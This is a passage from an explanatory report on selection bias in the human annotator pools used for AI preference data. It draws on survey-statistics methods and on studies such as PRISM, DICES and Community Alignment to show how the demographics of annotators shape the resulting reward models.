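Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Delphi-Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April 2021. Their calculation accounts for both the weights and bias, while Kish's formula leaves out bias.

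All three surveys used weights. As Barkay, Cobb and colleagues (2020) explain in *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey*, Facebook first weighted respondents to resemble its users, then to match US adults by state, age and gender. It did not weight by education, and people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted sample, compared with 39% of adults. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high.

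Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Axios-Ipsos drew on a panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by mail from random addresses, providing tablets to people without internet access at home. About half of those invited took part, compared with 6–8% for Household Pulse and 1% for Delphi-Facebook. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, it overestimated vaccination by two points, while Delphi-Facebook was 11 points too high at the time.

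Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defend the Delphi-Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accept that it overestimated vaccination but say that its purpose was to track changes and compare places, and that Meng's formula covers only averages. By early May, the survey's ranking of states had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. They also point out that the error can come from false answers as well as selection.

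Their defence works when the bias is similar everywhere. A reward model also needs only relative scores, so annotators who were equally generous to every response would do no harm. But the enthusiasts' preference for long answers raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones, and the reward model learns this difference.

Annotator pools are far smaller than these surveys, so chance accounts for more of their error. With 40 annotators in the enthusiast example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%, which nearly includes the true figure. With 6,400, about as many as worked on HelpSteer3, it runs from 63% to 65%. But the larger pool is hardly more accurate. Counting both bias and chance, the pool of 40 is about as accurate as a random sample of 9 people, and the pool of 6,400 is about as accurate as a random sample of 11.

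Bradley and colleagues could calculate the correlation because official counts of vaccinations existed. A developer has no such benchmark for preferences, but could ask annotators about something whose rate in the population is known, such as whether they voted. A large gap between the annotators' rate and the population's would show that the pool is unrepresentative. However, a pool could match the population on voting and still have unusual preferences about chatbot responses.

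### Reporting what remains unknown

A developer that cannot correct for hidden selection can still report how wrong the result might be. The most cautious method is to calculate worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski introduced for this purpose in 1989. The developer assumes first that everyone who declined would have given one answer, then that they all would have given the other.

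Suppose 30% of the people the developer invited from the enthusiasts' cell took part, and 64% of them preferred the long answer. The population share that prefers the long answer is then between 19% (0.3 × 0.64), if everyone else prefers the short answer, and 89% (0.19 + 0.70), if everyone else prefers the long one. This range includes the true figure of 49%, but also almost any other plausible figure, and the long answer's lead could be from −1.4 to 2.1 points. If only 1% took part, the range would be from under 1% to over 99%. In the Norwegian survey, where nearly half took part, the bounds on employment were 30% and 83%.

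Assumptions can narrow the range. If the developer assumes that the share among people who declined is within 25 points of the share among annotators, the bounds become 47% and 82%. This range is only as credible as the 25-point limit. Even assumptions that seem mild can exclude the truth. When Dutz and colleagues assumed that participants and non-participants differed in the direction that the prizes suggested, the bounds became much narrower but missed the true value for all six outcomes.

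Sensitivity analysis instead varies the assumed strength of hidden selection and shows how the result changes. Suppose people who prefer the long answer are k times as likely to join the pool as people who prefer the short one. The odds of preferring the long answer in the population are then the odds in the pool divided by k. The table shows the results for the pool's 64%.

| k | Population share preferring the long answer | Lead of the long answer |
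|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden selection) | 64% | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 47% | −0.12 |
| 3 | 37% | −0.52 |

The majority changes at k = 1.78, so a developer who reports that the public prefers the long answer is assuming that k is below 1.78. In the example, k is actually 1.85. Enthusiasts are about nine times as likely as others to join, but k is much smaller than nine because many enthusiasts prefer short answers and many other people prefer long ones.

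It is hard to decide which values of k are plausible. Measured characteristics offer some guidance. If weighting by education changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, hidden selection would have to be about three times as strong, on a logarithmic scale, to reverse the majority. But hidden characteristics may matter as much as education, or more. The value of k can also differ between pairs of responses, because enthusiasm may affect choices about length but not tone.

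Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, criticize sensitivity analysis for relying on ad hoc choices that can make its bounds too loose. They bound how badly an already trained model could perform in the population when the joint population distribution is known for only some of the characteristics that affect selection. The other characteristics must still be recorded in the sample, so the method would not help with enthusiasm that nobody measured. It also doesn't predict what a model would have learned from other people.

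No published work seems to apply Heckman's model, worst-case bounds for people who declined, or this kind of sensitivity analysis to preference data. Howe tested the selection model on simulated data, house prices, wine ratings and other datasets, but not on preference comparisons.

### Measuring more characteristics

Many survey researchers would rather measure the hidden characteristic than model it. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a series on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes this as the main reply to Bailey. If people interested in politics are more likely to answer polls, pollsters can ask about that interest and adjust for it. In the enthusiast example, a developer who measured enthusiasm perfectly and knew that 30% of the cell were enthusiasts could recover the correct 49% by ordinary post-stratification.

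An imperfect measure helps much less. Suppose the developer asks whether people use a chatbot every day, and 80% of enthusiasts and 20% of the others say yes. Weighting by the answer lowers the estimate only from 64% to 60%. If 95% of enthusiasts and 5% of the others said yes, the estimate would be 53%.

Polling offers some support for richer measures. For example, adjusting for party removed false swings from the Xbox polls. But selection can continue within parties. *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys* (Bailey, 2024) analyzes a 2019 survey in which hidden selection may have made Trump's support look too high among Republicans and too low among Democrats, errors that weighting by party would not remove.

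For annotators, the obvious candidates are politics, use of AI and attitudes towards it. *Bias in the Loop* found that attitudes towards AI were related to how annotators handled its suggestions, even in a task with objectively correct answers. But more than half the annotators skipped the survey that measured those attitudes, so a developer would probably have to make such questions part of the paid work.

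The developer would also need a survey of how common each attitude is in the target population. If enthusiasts are more likely to answer surveys about technology, the survey will overestimate their share, and weighting to that estimate will leave part of the error uncorrected.

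## How far preferences differ between groups

Weighting annotators helps only where groups prefer different responses, so the case for correcting a pool depends on how much the groups differ and on which prompts they differ.

### Studies with varied participants

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the UK and the US, they set quotas of at least 300 people and matched them to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though the samples were still somewhat skewed. Elsewhere they balanced the samples by gender where they could. Everyone had to know English, and the participants overall were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

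Most participants had six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt. The participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100.

One study sorted 70% of its participants' opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the choice of topic. After adjustment for the type of conversation, 11% of the effects were significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion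 less than Americans did. Still, interests overlapped a great deal. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% came from people at least as diverse as a random selection would be.

Groups also ranked the models differently. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower than in the overall ranking. In Asia a small Llama model was seven places lower, and in Africa a small Mistral model was seven places higher. Chance probably explains part of this, because rankings from samples of 100 random participants were so noisy that they hardly separated the top ten models. Rankings changed with the subject too. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues used equal numbers of each type of conversation, but people still chose their own topics, so a group that raises different topics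 can seem to prefer different models even if it would judge the same answers the way everyone else does.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small panel picked one model for everybody. In the US, panels of 100 men tended to pick models that the whole sample rated lower than those picked by representative panels. Panels of 100 white participants picked models that the whole sample rated higher than representative panels' picks, but that non-white participants rated lower. Even the most popular model in the US was the favorite in fewer than half (45%) of the sets of answers that included it.

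PRISM participants mostly judged different conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, a Google study of chatbot safety, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had everyone judge the same ones, so differences in topic could not explain why annotators disagreed. They recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, and dropped 19 for careless work. The other 104 each judged 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. If an annotator answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias and similar problems, the researchers recorded that annotator's rating of the conversation as unsafe.

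Annotators judged the chatbot conversations unsafe a third of the time. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino annotators agreed with one another most on one measure, while on two others white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least. These measures show how consistent each group was, not whether one group finds chatbots less safe than another. Each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 members, so when a conversation splits a group evenly, the group's share of "unsafe" verdicts has a standard error of 10 to 14 percentage points. Only patterns across many conversations can show a reliable gap. The clearest gap was between annotators and Google's safety experts, who disagreed with the annotator majority on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, only the expert thought the conversation was unsafe.

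Meta's Community Alignment project collected its dataset from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. For the same project, YouGov separately surveyed about 15,000 people in those countries, using samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Each survey respondent saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. One response was a Llama model's normal answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values, for example a traditional answer, a secular one and one in between.

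They placed the choices on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to concern with individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations. Matching annotators to the population by country alone would therefore leave a lot of variation in values uncontrolled.

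OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt, and the prompts were ones where people's values might lead them to want different answers. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the reasoning model about 80% of the time, and less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. This average could include a minority who agreed much less often. If a tenth of the participants agreed only half the time, the average would still be 80% if the rest agreed about 83% of the time. The reasoning model had also learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's.

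The same participants wrote and rated reasons for their preferences, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these reasons as a dataset in *CoVal*. The dataset contains about 15,000 of these reasons, called criteria, for 986 prompts, with ratings from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Some criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version therefore often reflects the dominant views among participants.

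The researchers tested the criteria on new responses with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. The response that better met the criteria won just over 60% of individual judgments. But when the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the criteria correctly predicted the order of about 75% of pairs.

### Group averages and individual choices

A demographic characteristic can be nearly useless for predicting individual preferences and still matter a great deal for the population average.

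Suppose two groups are equal in size, and 80% of group A and 60% of group B prefer response 1. Group membership explains under 5% of the variance in people's choices. Knowing someone's group doesn't even change the best guess about their choice, which is response 1 for both groups. But if 90% of the annotators come from group A, 78% of annotators will prefer response 1, compared with 70% of the population. This raises response 1's lead in Bradley–Terry score from 0.85 to 1.27 points.

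The error in the average is the gap between the groups (20 points) multiplied by the error in group A's share of the pool (40 points), which gives 8 points. This calculation omits individual variation within the groups, which mostly cancels out in a large pool. Enlarging the pool does not remove the error caused by the gap between groups.

Even features that plainly matter often explain little of the variance in preference data. In PRISM, an answer's length, its formatting, whether it was a refusal, and similar features together explained only 6% of the variance in scores.

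The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help to predict individual annotators' judgments, using about 112,000 judgments by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned from each annotator's past judgments. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and compared this version with one that assigned people to groups at random.

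Adding the real demographic groups did not significantly improve the model's scores. For women, for example, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. But the basic model already had at least some of each person's own judgments, which may have reflected anything demographics could have added. A developer estimating the preferences of people missing from the data has no past judgments from them.

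The more relevant test is therefore on new annotators. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on five sets of ratings by 2,614 Americans, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and, in the DICES data, safety. Including annotators' age, gender, race and education slightly improved predictions for people in the training data, and including an identification number for each person improved them much more. For new people, demographics barely helped.

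The small benefit for familiar annotators came mostly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. If only one annotator was a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a degree, that description identified her, and the model learned her habits. There was no consistent gain for people who shared their description with many others. But the evidence is mixed, as Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identification numbers made them worse.

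These tests scored the model on whether it picked the right rating for each person. Post-stratification can still be useful when demographics don't improve that score, as in the example of groups A and B, where knowing a person's group would not change the prediction. But the results are a reason for caution about MRP, which can fill in sparse or empty cells only if its regression finds a relation between demographics and preferences that also holds for new people.

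*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 papers, recommends using demographic characteristics to define and check a reference population, not to assume that each group has one view. It also shows how a correct average can hide errors about groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, a model that reverses the two figures still predicts the overall 50% correctly.

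### Why some tasks show group differences and others do not

Some studies of text labeling have found clear differences between groups of annotators, while others have found none. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* cites a 2022 study by Laura Biester and others that found no significant differences between men and women on four tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also cites work by Nitesh Goyal and others that found LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic comments as more toxic than other annotators did.

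A plausible explanation is that Goyal's annotators were judging attacks on their own group, while gender has little to do with whether one sentence implies another. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the broad definition of toxicity in their data may have hidden such effects. They expect demographics to help more when a comment concerns the annotator's own group.

Group differences can also vary between labels within one project. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers labeled social media posts about US elections. The researchers measured group differences with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. For a yes-or-no label, its square is the share of variance that group membership explains. Political ideology had a V of 0.17 for the hate speech label, or about 3% of the variance, and Republicans used that label more than others. Education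 was related to use of the hate speech, sensationalism and speculation labels, with V between about 0.07 and 0.13, but not significantly to use of the conspiracy or satire labels.

How much groups differ also depends on the characteristic being compared. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), men and women did not differ significantly in which tweets they called sexist, but labels did differ by ethnicity and region. Annotators from Africa had only 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist, a difference that a study of only Americans could not have found. If half of the comparison group called a tweet sexist, only about 6% of annotators from Africa would be expected to do so.

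In a study of tweets labeled for sexism, differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, which left 8% for demographics and everything else. That split depends on which tweets the researchers used. If most are plainly sexist or plainly harmless, annotators will mostly agree, and demographics will explain little of the variation even if groups are far apart on the disputed tweets. Similarly, a preference dataset full of spreadsheet questions could show a tiny average effect of ideology even if the effect on welfare questions is large. A developer should therefore estimate group differences separately by topic before deciding they are too small to correct.

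Most of this research also concerns labels such as "toxic" or "sexist", not choices between two chatbot responses. A group that applies a label more readily does not necessarily prefer different responses.

### Differences in how people use a scale

Some apparent differences in preference only reflect how annotators use the rating scale. Psychometricians call annotators severe if they give lower scores than others for the same work, and call the habit of avoiding both ends of the scale centrality. If older annotators are more severe, they will seem to like a chatbot less than younger ones do, even if both groups would choose the same responses.

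In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) separate these habits from quality with the many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. For two neighboring points on a rating scale, k − 1 and k, it sets:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that the annotator gives the response a score of k, and θ is the response's quality. δ is how hard it is to score well on a criterion such as accuracy, and ρ is the annotator's severity. τ_k is the threshold for moving up to k, which can differ between annotators and so captures centrality. An annotator whose severity is 1 higher than another's has 63% lower odds of giving the same response the higher of two neighboring scores. To estimate the model, researchers need annotators who score some of the same responses. Otherwise, they couldn't tell a harsh annotator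 from a bad set of responses.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 annotators' ratings of news summaries that OpenAI collected for its 2020 research on summarization. Three annotators were mostly harsher than the rest and three were more lenient. In the raw averages, a summarizer trained on reference summaries narrowly beat one tuned on human feedback. A scoring model without annotator terms reversed their order, and adding severity and thresholds changed the ranking further. The new ranking is tentative because the researchers had to fit a separate model to each summarizer after they could not fit one to all of them together.

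An annotator's severity cancels out in a preference comparison because the same person judges both responses. It matters when developers compare scores from different people, or when each annotator decides how bad a response must be to count as "unsafe", as in DICES.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits after a reward model has been trained. The method assumes that each annotator turns the reward model's score r into a rating s in their own way:

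s = α × r + β + error

The slope α is how much an annotator's rating rises for each extra point of reward, and β is the annotator's baseline. Raj estimates both for each annotator, then pulls the estimates towards the average, using the same partial pooling that MRP applies to small cells.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants, each with at least six ratings. With one slope and baseline for everyone, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points out of 100. Separate estimates for each person reduced it to 23.7, and pulling those estimates towards the average reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the original error. Correcting baselines alone reduced the error by 7.5%, so most of the benefit came from accounting for how generously or severely each person rates in general.

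The method did not improve predictions of which of two responses a person would prefer. Accuracy was 68.3% with and without it, because changing the baseline or multiplying every score by a positive slope leaves the order of the responses unchanged. The method also made predictions worse for 28% of participants. Raj notes that it pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which could erase real differences if those people come from underrepresented groups.

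Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the slopes and baselines. Only the relation between gender and the baseline remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Demographic weights would therefore do little to correct for severity in PRISM. But a low baseline can reflect a real preference as well as a scoring habit, since a participant who dislikes chatbots' style in general would also score most answers low.

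### Answers invented on the spot

People also answer questions they had no opinion on until someone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that removing inconsistent annotators changed many verdicts about harm, base their argument on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same question at different times had little in common on several issues.

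The same person sometimes gives different scores to near-identical material. An analysis of PRISM found 683 cases in which the same person had scored near-identical material twice, and in 20% of them the scores differed by 15 points or more. The figure was 36% for similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

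Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, in each of which the same person had given different scores to an identical prompt and response. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, and that in another 14 the person had formed one on the spot. One participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers picked only cases where the scores disagreed, these figures do not show how many annotations overall lack a real preference.

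In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. This gap seems to be the source of the 13-point shift that the paper's summary attributes to filtering. If the halves contributed equally, dropping the less consistent one would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. Part of the gap may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points, so high ratings and consistency would go together even if everyone were equally careful.

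Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. Filtering would therefore probably not change the mix of ages or political views much in this dataset, although 100 people are too few to rule out small effects.

The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statistical models can handle inconsistent annotators, for instance by estimating a separate error rate for each one. A person who picks response A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model is designed to learn from such probabilities. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the person has a real but wavering preference, but object that the same models cannot distinguish such a preference from no preference, or from a reaction to the wording.

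The reply is convincing for estimating a population's average if the errors are random, because random errors move shares towards 50% without changing which option has the majority. It is weaker if the errors lean in one direction, as they may in the harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also concede that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering the abstract questions in older surveys.

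Repeating questions does not reveal every problem of this kind, because annotators can answer consistently and still interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. If each reading is more common in a different group, the groups will appear to have different preferences when they have answered different questions. Clearer instructions, rather than weighting, would fix this.

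### Preferences for responses that nobody saw

Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators with firm preferences can choose only among the responses they are shown. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, religious annotators pick the one they like best, and the dataset doesn't show that they wanted something else. Weighting their choices more heavily only gives more influence to their preference for one secular answer over another.

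*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports tests of 21 language models on the prompts from its five-country survey. The models' English answers nearly always expressed secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of participants' preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, as developers often do to collect preferences, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. Extra weight for traditional annotators could therefore increase support for a traditional answer only in the 15% of sets that included one.

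The researchers also tested the most extreme change of annotators possible, a pool in which everyone holds the same single value. To simulate this, they had GPT-4o choose the response to each PRISM prompt that best fitted that value. They then tuned Llama models on the choices with several methods, including DPO. When GPT-4o chose among PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the tuned models expressed the value hardly more often than the untuned models did, and won only about half of the head-to-head comparisons.

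When the researchers instead asked one model to write four responses together, representing diverse values, the tuned models now won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o made mistakes as both annotator and judge, but it had both roles in both conditions, so the difference came from the responses.

Community Alignment uses this method for the opening prompt of each conversation, with three varied responses and one ordinary Llama response. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also see how people disagree about the same responses. Asking for varied responses raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded response from 30% to 53%. Many sets still lacked one or the other, and a developer can measure such gaps only for values that someone thought to check.

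## Models trained on different groups of annotators

If groups of annotators prefer different responses, models trained on their judgments should differ too. A few studies have trained models on separate groups and measured the difference. These studies are the most direct evidence of how a new annotator pool would change a model.

### OpenAI's held-out annotators

In the best-known early test, reward models for InstructGPT predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other annotators. Ouyang and colleagues also had unscreened annotators, who had produced no training data, judge the finished language models' responses. These annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the training annotators did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the models had not simply overfitted to the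 training annotators.

Neither test provides much evidence about the public's preferences. The reward models were tested only on people who had passed the same screening as the annotators they were trained on. The unscreened annotators came from the same vendors, and they had an easier comparison to make because GPT-3 more often failed to follow the instruction at all. People with quite different tastes could therefore agree that InstructGPT was better.

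Accuracy can also miss how much a reward model depends on its annotators. In the earlier weighting example, response 1 wins 78% of choices in the pool and 60% in the population. Reward models trained on either group favor response 1, so both predict 60% of the population's choices correctly. But the model trained on the pool gives response 1 a much larger lead in score, which tuning then enlarges. A reward model trained on unrepresentative annotators could therefore predict the public's choices as accurately as one trained on the public and still produce a very different language model.

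A newer figure comes from PRISM, which has a much more varied pool of annotators. Raj trained a reward model on the preferences of 1,113 participants, and it correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices made by 278 others. That is lower than OpenAI's 69.6%, but the two projects used different prompts, responses and ways of recording preferences, so differences between the annotators may explain little of the gap.

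### Separate models for men and women, left and right

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tuned language models on the ratings of one demographic group at a time. They recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and excluded about a quarter for careless or rushed work, which left 1,095 participants. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

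All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why women are so annoying. The responses came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The participants therefore saw a wider range of opinion than most annotators do, on a subject where groups are likely to disagree.

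The paper's abstract reports that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that conservatives and Black participants rated them 27.9% and 44% higher on emotional awareness than liberals and White participants did. These are differences in odds. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. If half of White participants called a response emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. The corresponding figure for conservatives, if half of liberals did so, is 56%. (The 27.9% is actually the result for sensitivity. The one for emotional awareness is 27.1%.)

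Most characteristics made no clear difference. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Ali and colleagues estimated 70 demographic effects. Seven were significant, all with p-values of 0.01 or less, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result.

Each training experiment used DPO to tune one model on ratings from one group and a separate model on an equal number of ratings from another. The experiments covered seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the results were pooled. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

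Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. Those tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower than models tuned on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For example, tuning on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly change emotional awareness.

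Technical choices affected toxicity more than the annotators' gender did. The table includes a comparison of DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. For that comparison, the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

| Change in training | Reduction in toxicity (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.4 |
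| Five-point scale instead of two-point scale | 4.4 |
| All individual ratings instead of the majority's | 8.4 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 13.9 |

Some of these technical effects may come from the amount of data. The two-point version leaves out neutral ratings, and majority voting replaces about three ratings of each response with one label. When Ali and colleagues kept only responses on which everyone agreed, tuning reduced toxicity by 3.9 points, compared with 24.2 for all the ratings, but this left only about 15% of the responses. The amount of data can't fully explain the effects, though, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response, and it reduced toxicity by 22.9 points. An average preserves some information about how divided people were, which a majority vote discards.

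The choice of annotators seems to matter more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Tuning on everyone's ratings raised the emotional awareness score by 8.3 points over the untuned model, and the 5.0-point gap between the models tuned on liberals' and conservatives' ratings is more than half of that improvement. For toxicity, the gap between the models tuned on men's and women's ratings is about a seventh of the improvement from tuning on everyone's ratings.

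These experiments replaced one group entirely with another, while correcting a real pool would usually change the groups' shares by less. If the effect is proportional to the share, raising women from 44% of annotators, their share in the InstructGPT survey, to 51% would lower toxicity by about 0.2 points, and replacing a fifth of an all-liberal pool with conservatives would lower emotional awareness by one point. The effect might not be proportional, but the full gaps are probably a poor guide to what a modest correction would do.

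### Whether the groups caused the gaps

Conservatives and Black participants rated the responses higher for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps people who call most responses emotionally aware give a model less information about which ones are better. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also match liberals' and White participants' views of emotional awareness more closely. In that case, a model could learn exactly what Black participants value and still get a lower score. To find out, researchers would need to ask members of each group to judge the models tuned on their own group's ratings and on the other's.

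Ali and colleagues checked the scoring against two human experts, who agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. But the experts judged only 50 responses, so the agreement rate has a standard error of about five points. Random mistakes by GPT-4o-mini would make the differences between models look smaller than they are. If it more often misjudged the style that one group preferred, its mistakes could create a gap of five points where none existed.

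The training sets were also small. The 138 Black participants gave five ratings each, or 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the matching White set could be no larger. The rated responses came from a collection of 1,761. If the researchers drew the White set at random, only about a third of the responses in either set would also be in the other, so the two models would have learned from mostly different responses as well as from different people.

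Differences in how harshly annotators rate cancel out when one person compares two responses, but they may have added more noise here. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and each participant rated only five responses from the whole collection, so most training pairs probably combined ratings by different people. If a harsh annotator rated one response and a lenient annotator rated the other, the gap between their ratings could look like a difference in quality.

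Members of the same group often disagreed as well. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. Models trained on ratings from two random samples of women would therefore also differ.

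None of the four experiments included random samples of this kind. Using seven models does not make up for their absence, because all seven were tuned on the same two sets of ratings. If the White participants in one set happened to have unusual tastes, every model tuned on that set would reflect them. The reported p-values account for variation among models and among their responses, but not for the chance that other members of the same groups would have given different ratings.

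### Testing each model on the other group

Researchers can run a cross-group test without an AI judge. They train a separate model on each of two groups of annotators, then check how well each model predicts the choices of new people from both groups. Suppose the accuracies are as follows.

| | Tested on group A | Tested on group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on group A | 70% | 60% |
| Trained on group B | 69% | 61% |

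Each group's own model predicts its preferences only one point better than the other group's model does. This gain is a better measure of how much the groups' preferences differ than the ten points that group A's model loses when tested on group B. Most of that loss occurs because group A's members are easier to predict, and group B's model also does better on group A.

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in content moderation. The researchers showed 1,000 annotators 1,500 pairs of nearly identical comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. They then trained classifiers on the answers of separate demographic groups. The classifiers behaved differently, but a classifier trained on one group usually predicted that group's answers no better than the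 other classifiers did. All of them predicted the answers of certain groups better, such as people aged 38 and over.

Older people may have been easier to predict because they more often gave the most common answer, that moderators should treat both comments alike. Their odds of giving a different answer were 0.85 times those of younger annotators. If 70% of one group and 60% of another give the same answer, a classifier that always predicts that answer will do better on the first group, regardless of who supplied the training data.

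*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on reward models. For each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa, they tuned a copy of each of two existing reward models on data from PRISM participants from that country. They then tested each copy on other participants from the same country. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%, with a nine-point gain for Mexico and a two-point loss for South Africa. The larger model's average rose only from 62.6% to 62.9%.

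Oh and colleagues do not report, for example, how well the Chilean model predicted Mexicans' choices. The smaller model might have improved just as much on PRISM data from any country, because it had more to learn about this type of conversation. The results for single countries are also uncertain because the test sets were small. The researchers set aside 15% of participants for testing, so a country with just over 20 participants would have had about three people in its test set.

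They did include a random control for another part of their method, which keeps mainly the pairs where a country's participants disagreed with the original reward model. With the smaller model, this selection gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, against 60.3% for the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so the choice of pairs mattered. A similar control using the same number of pairs from another country would have tested whether nationality mattered.

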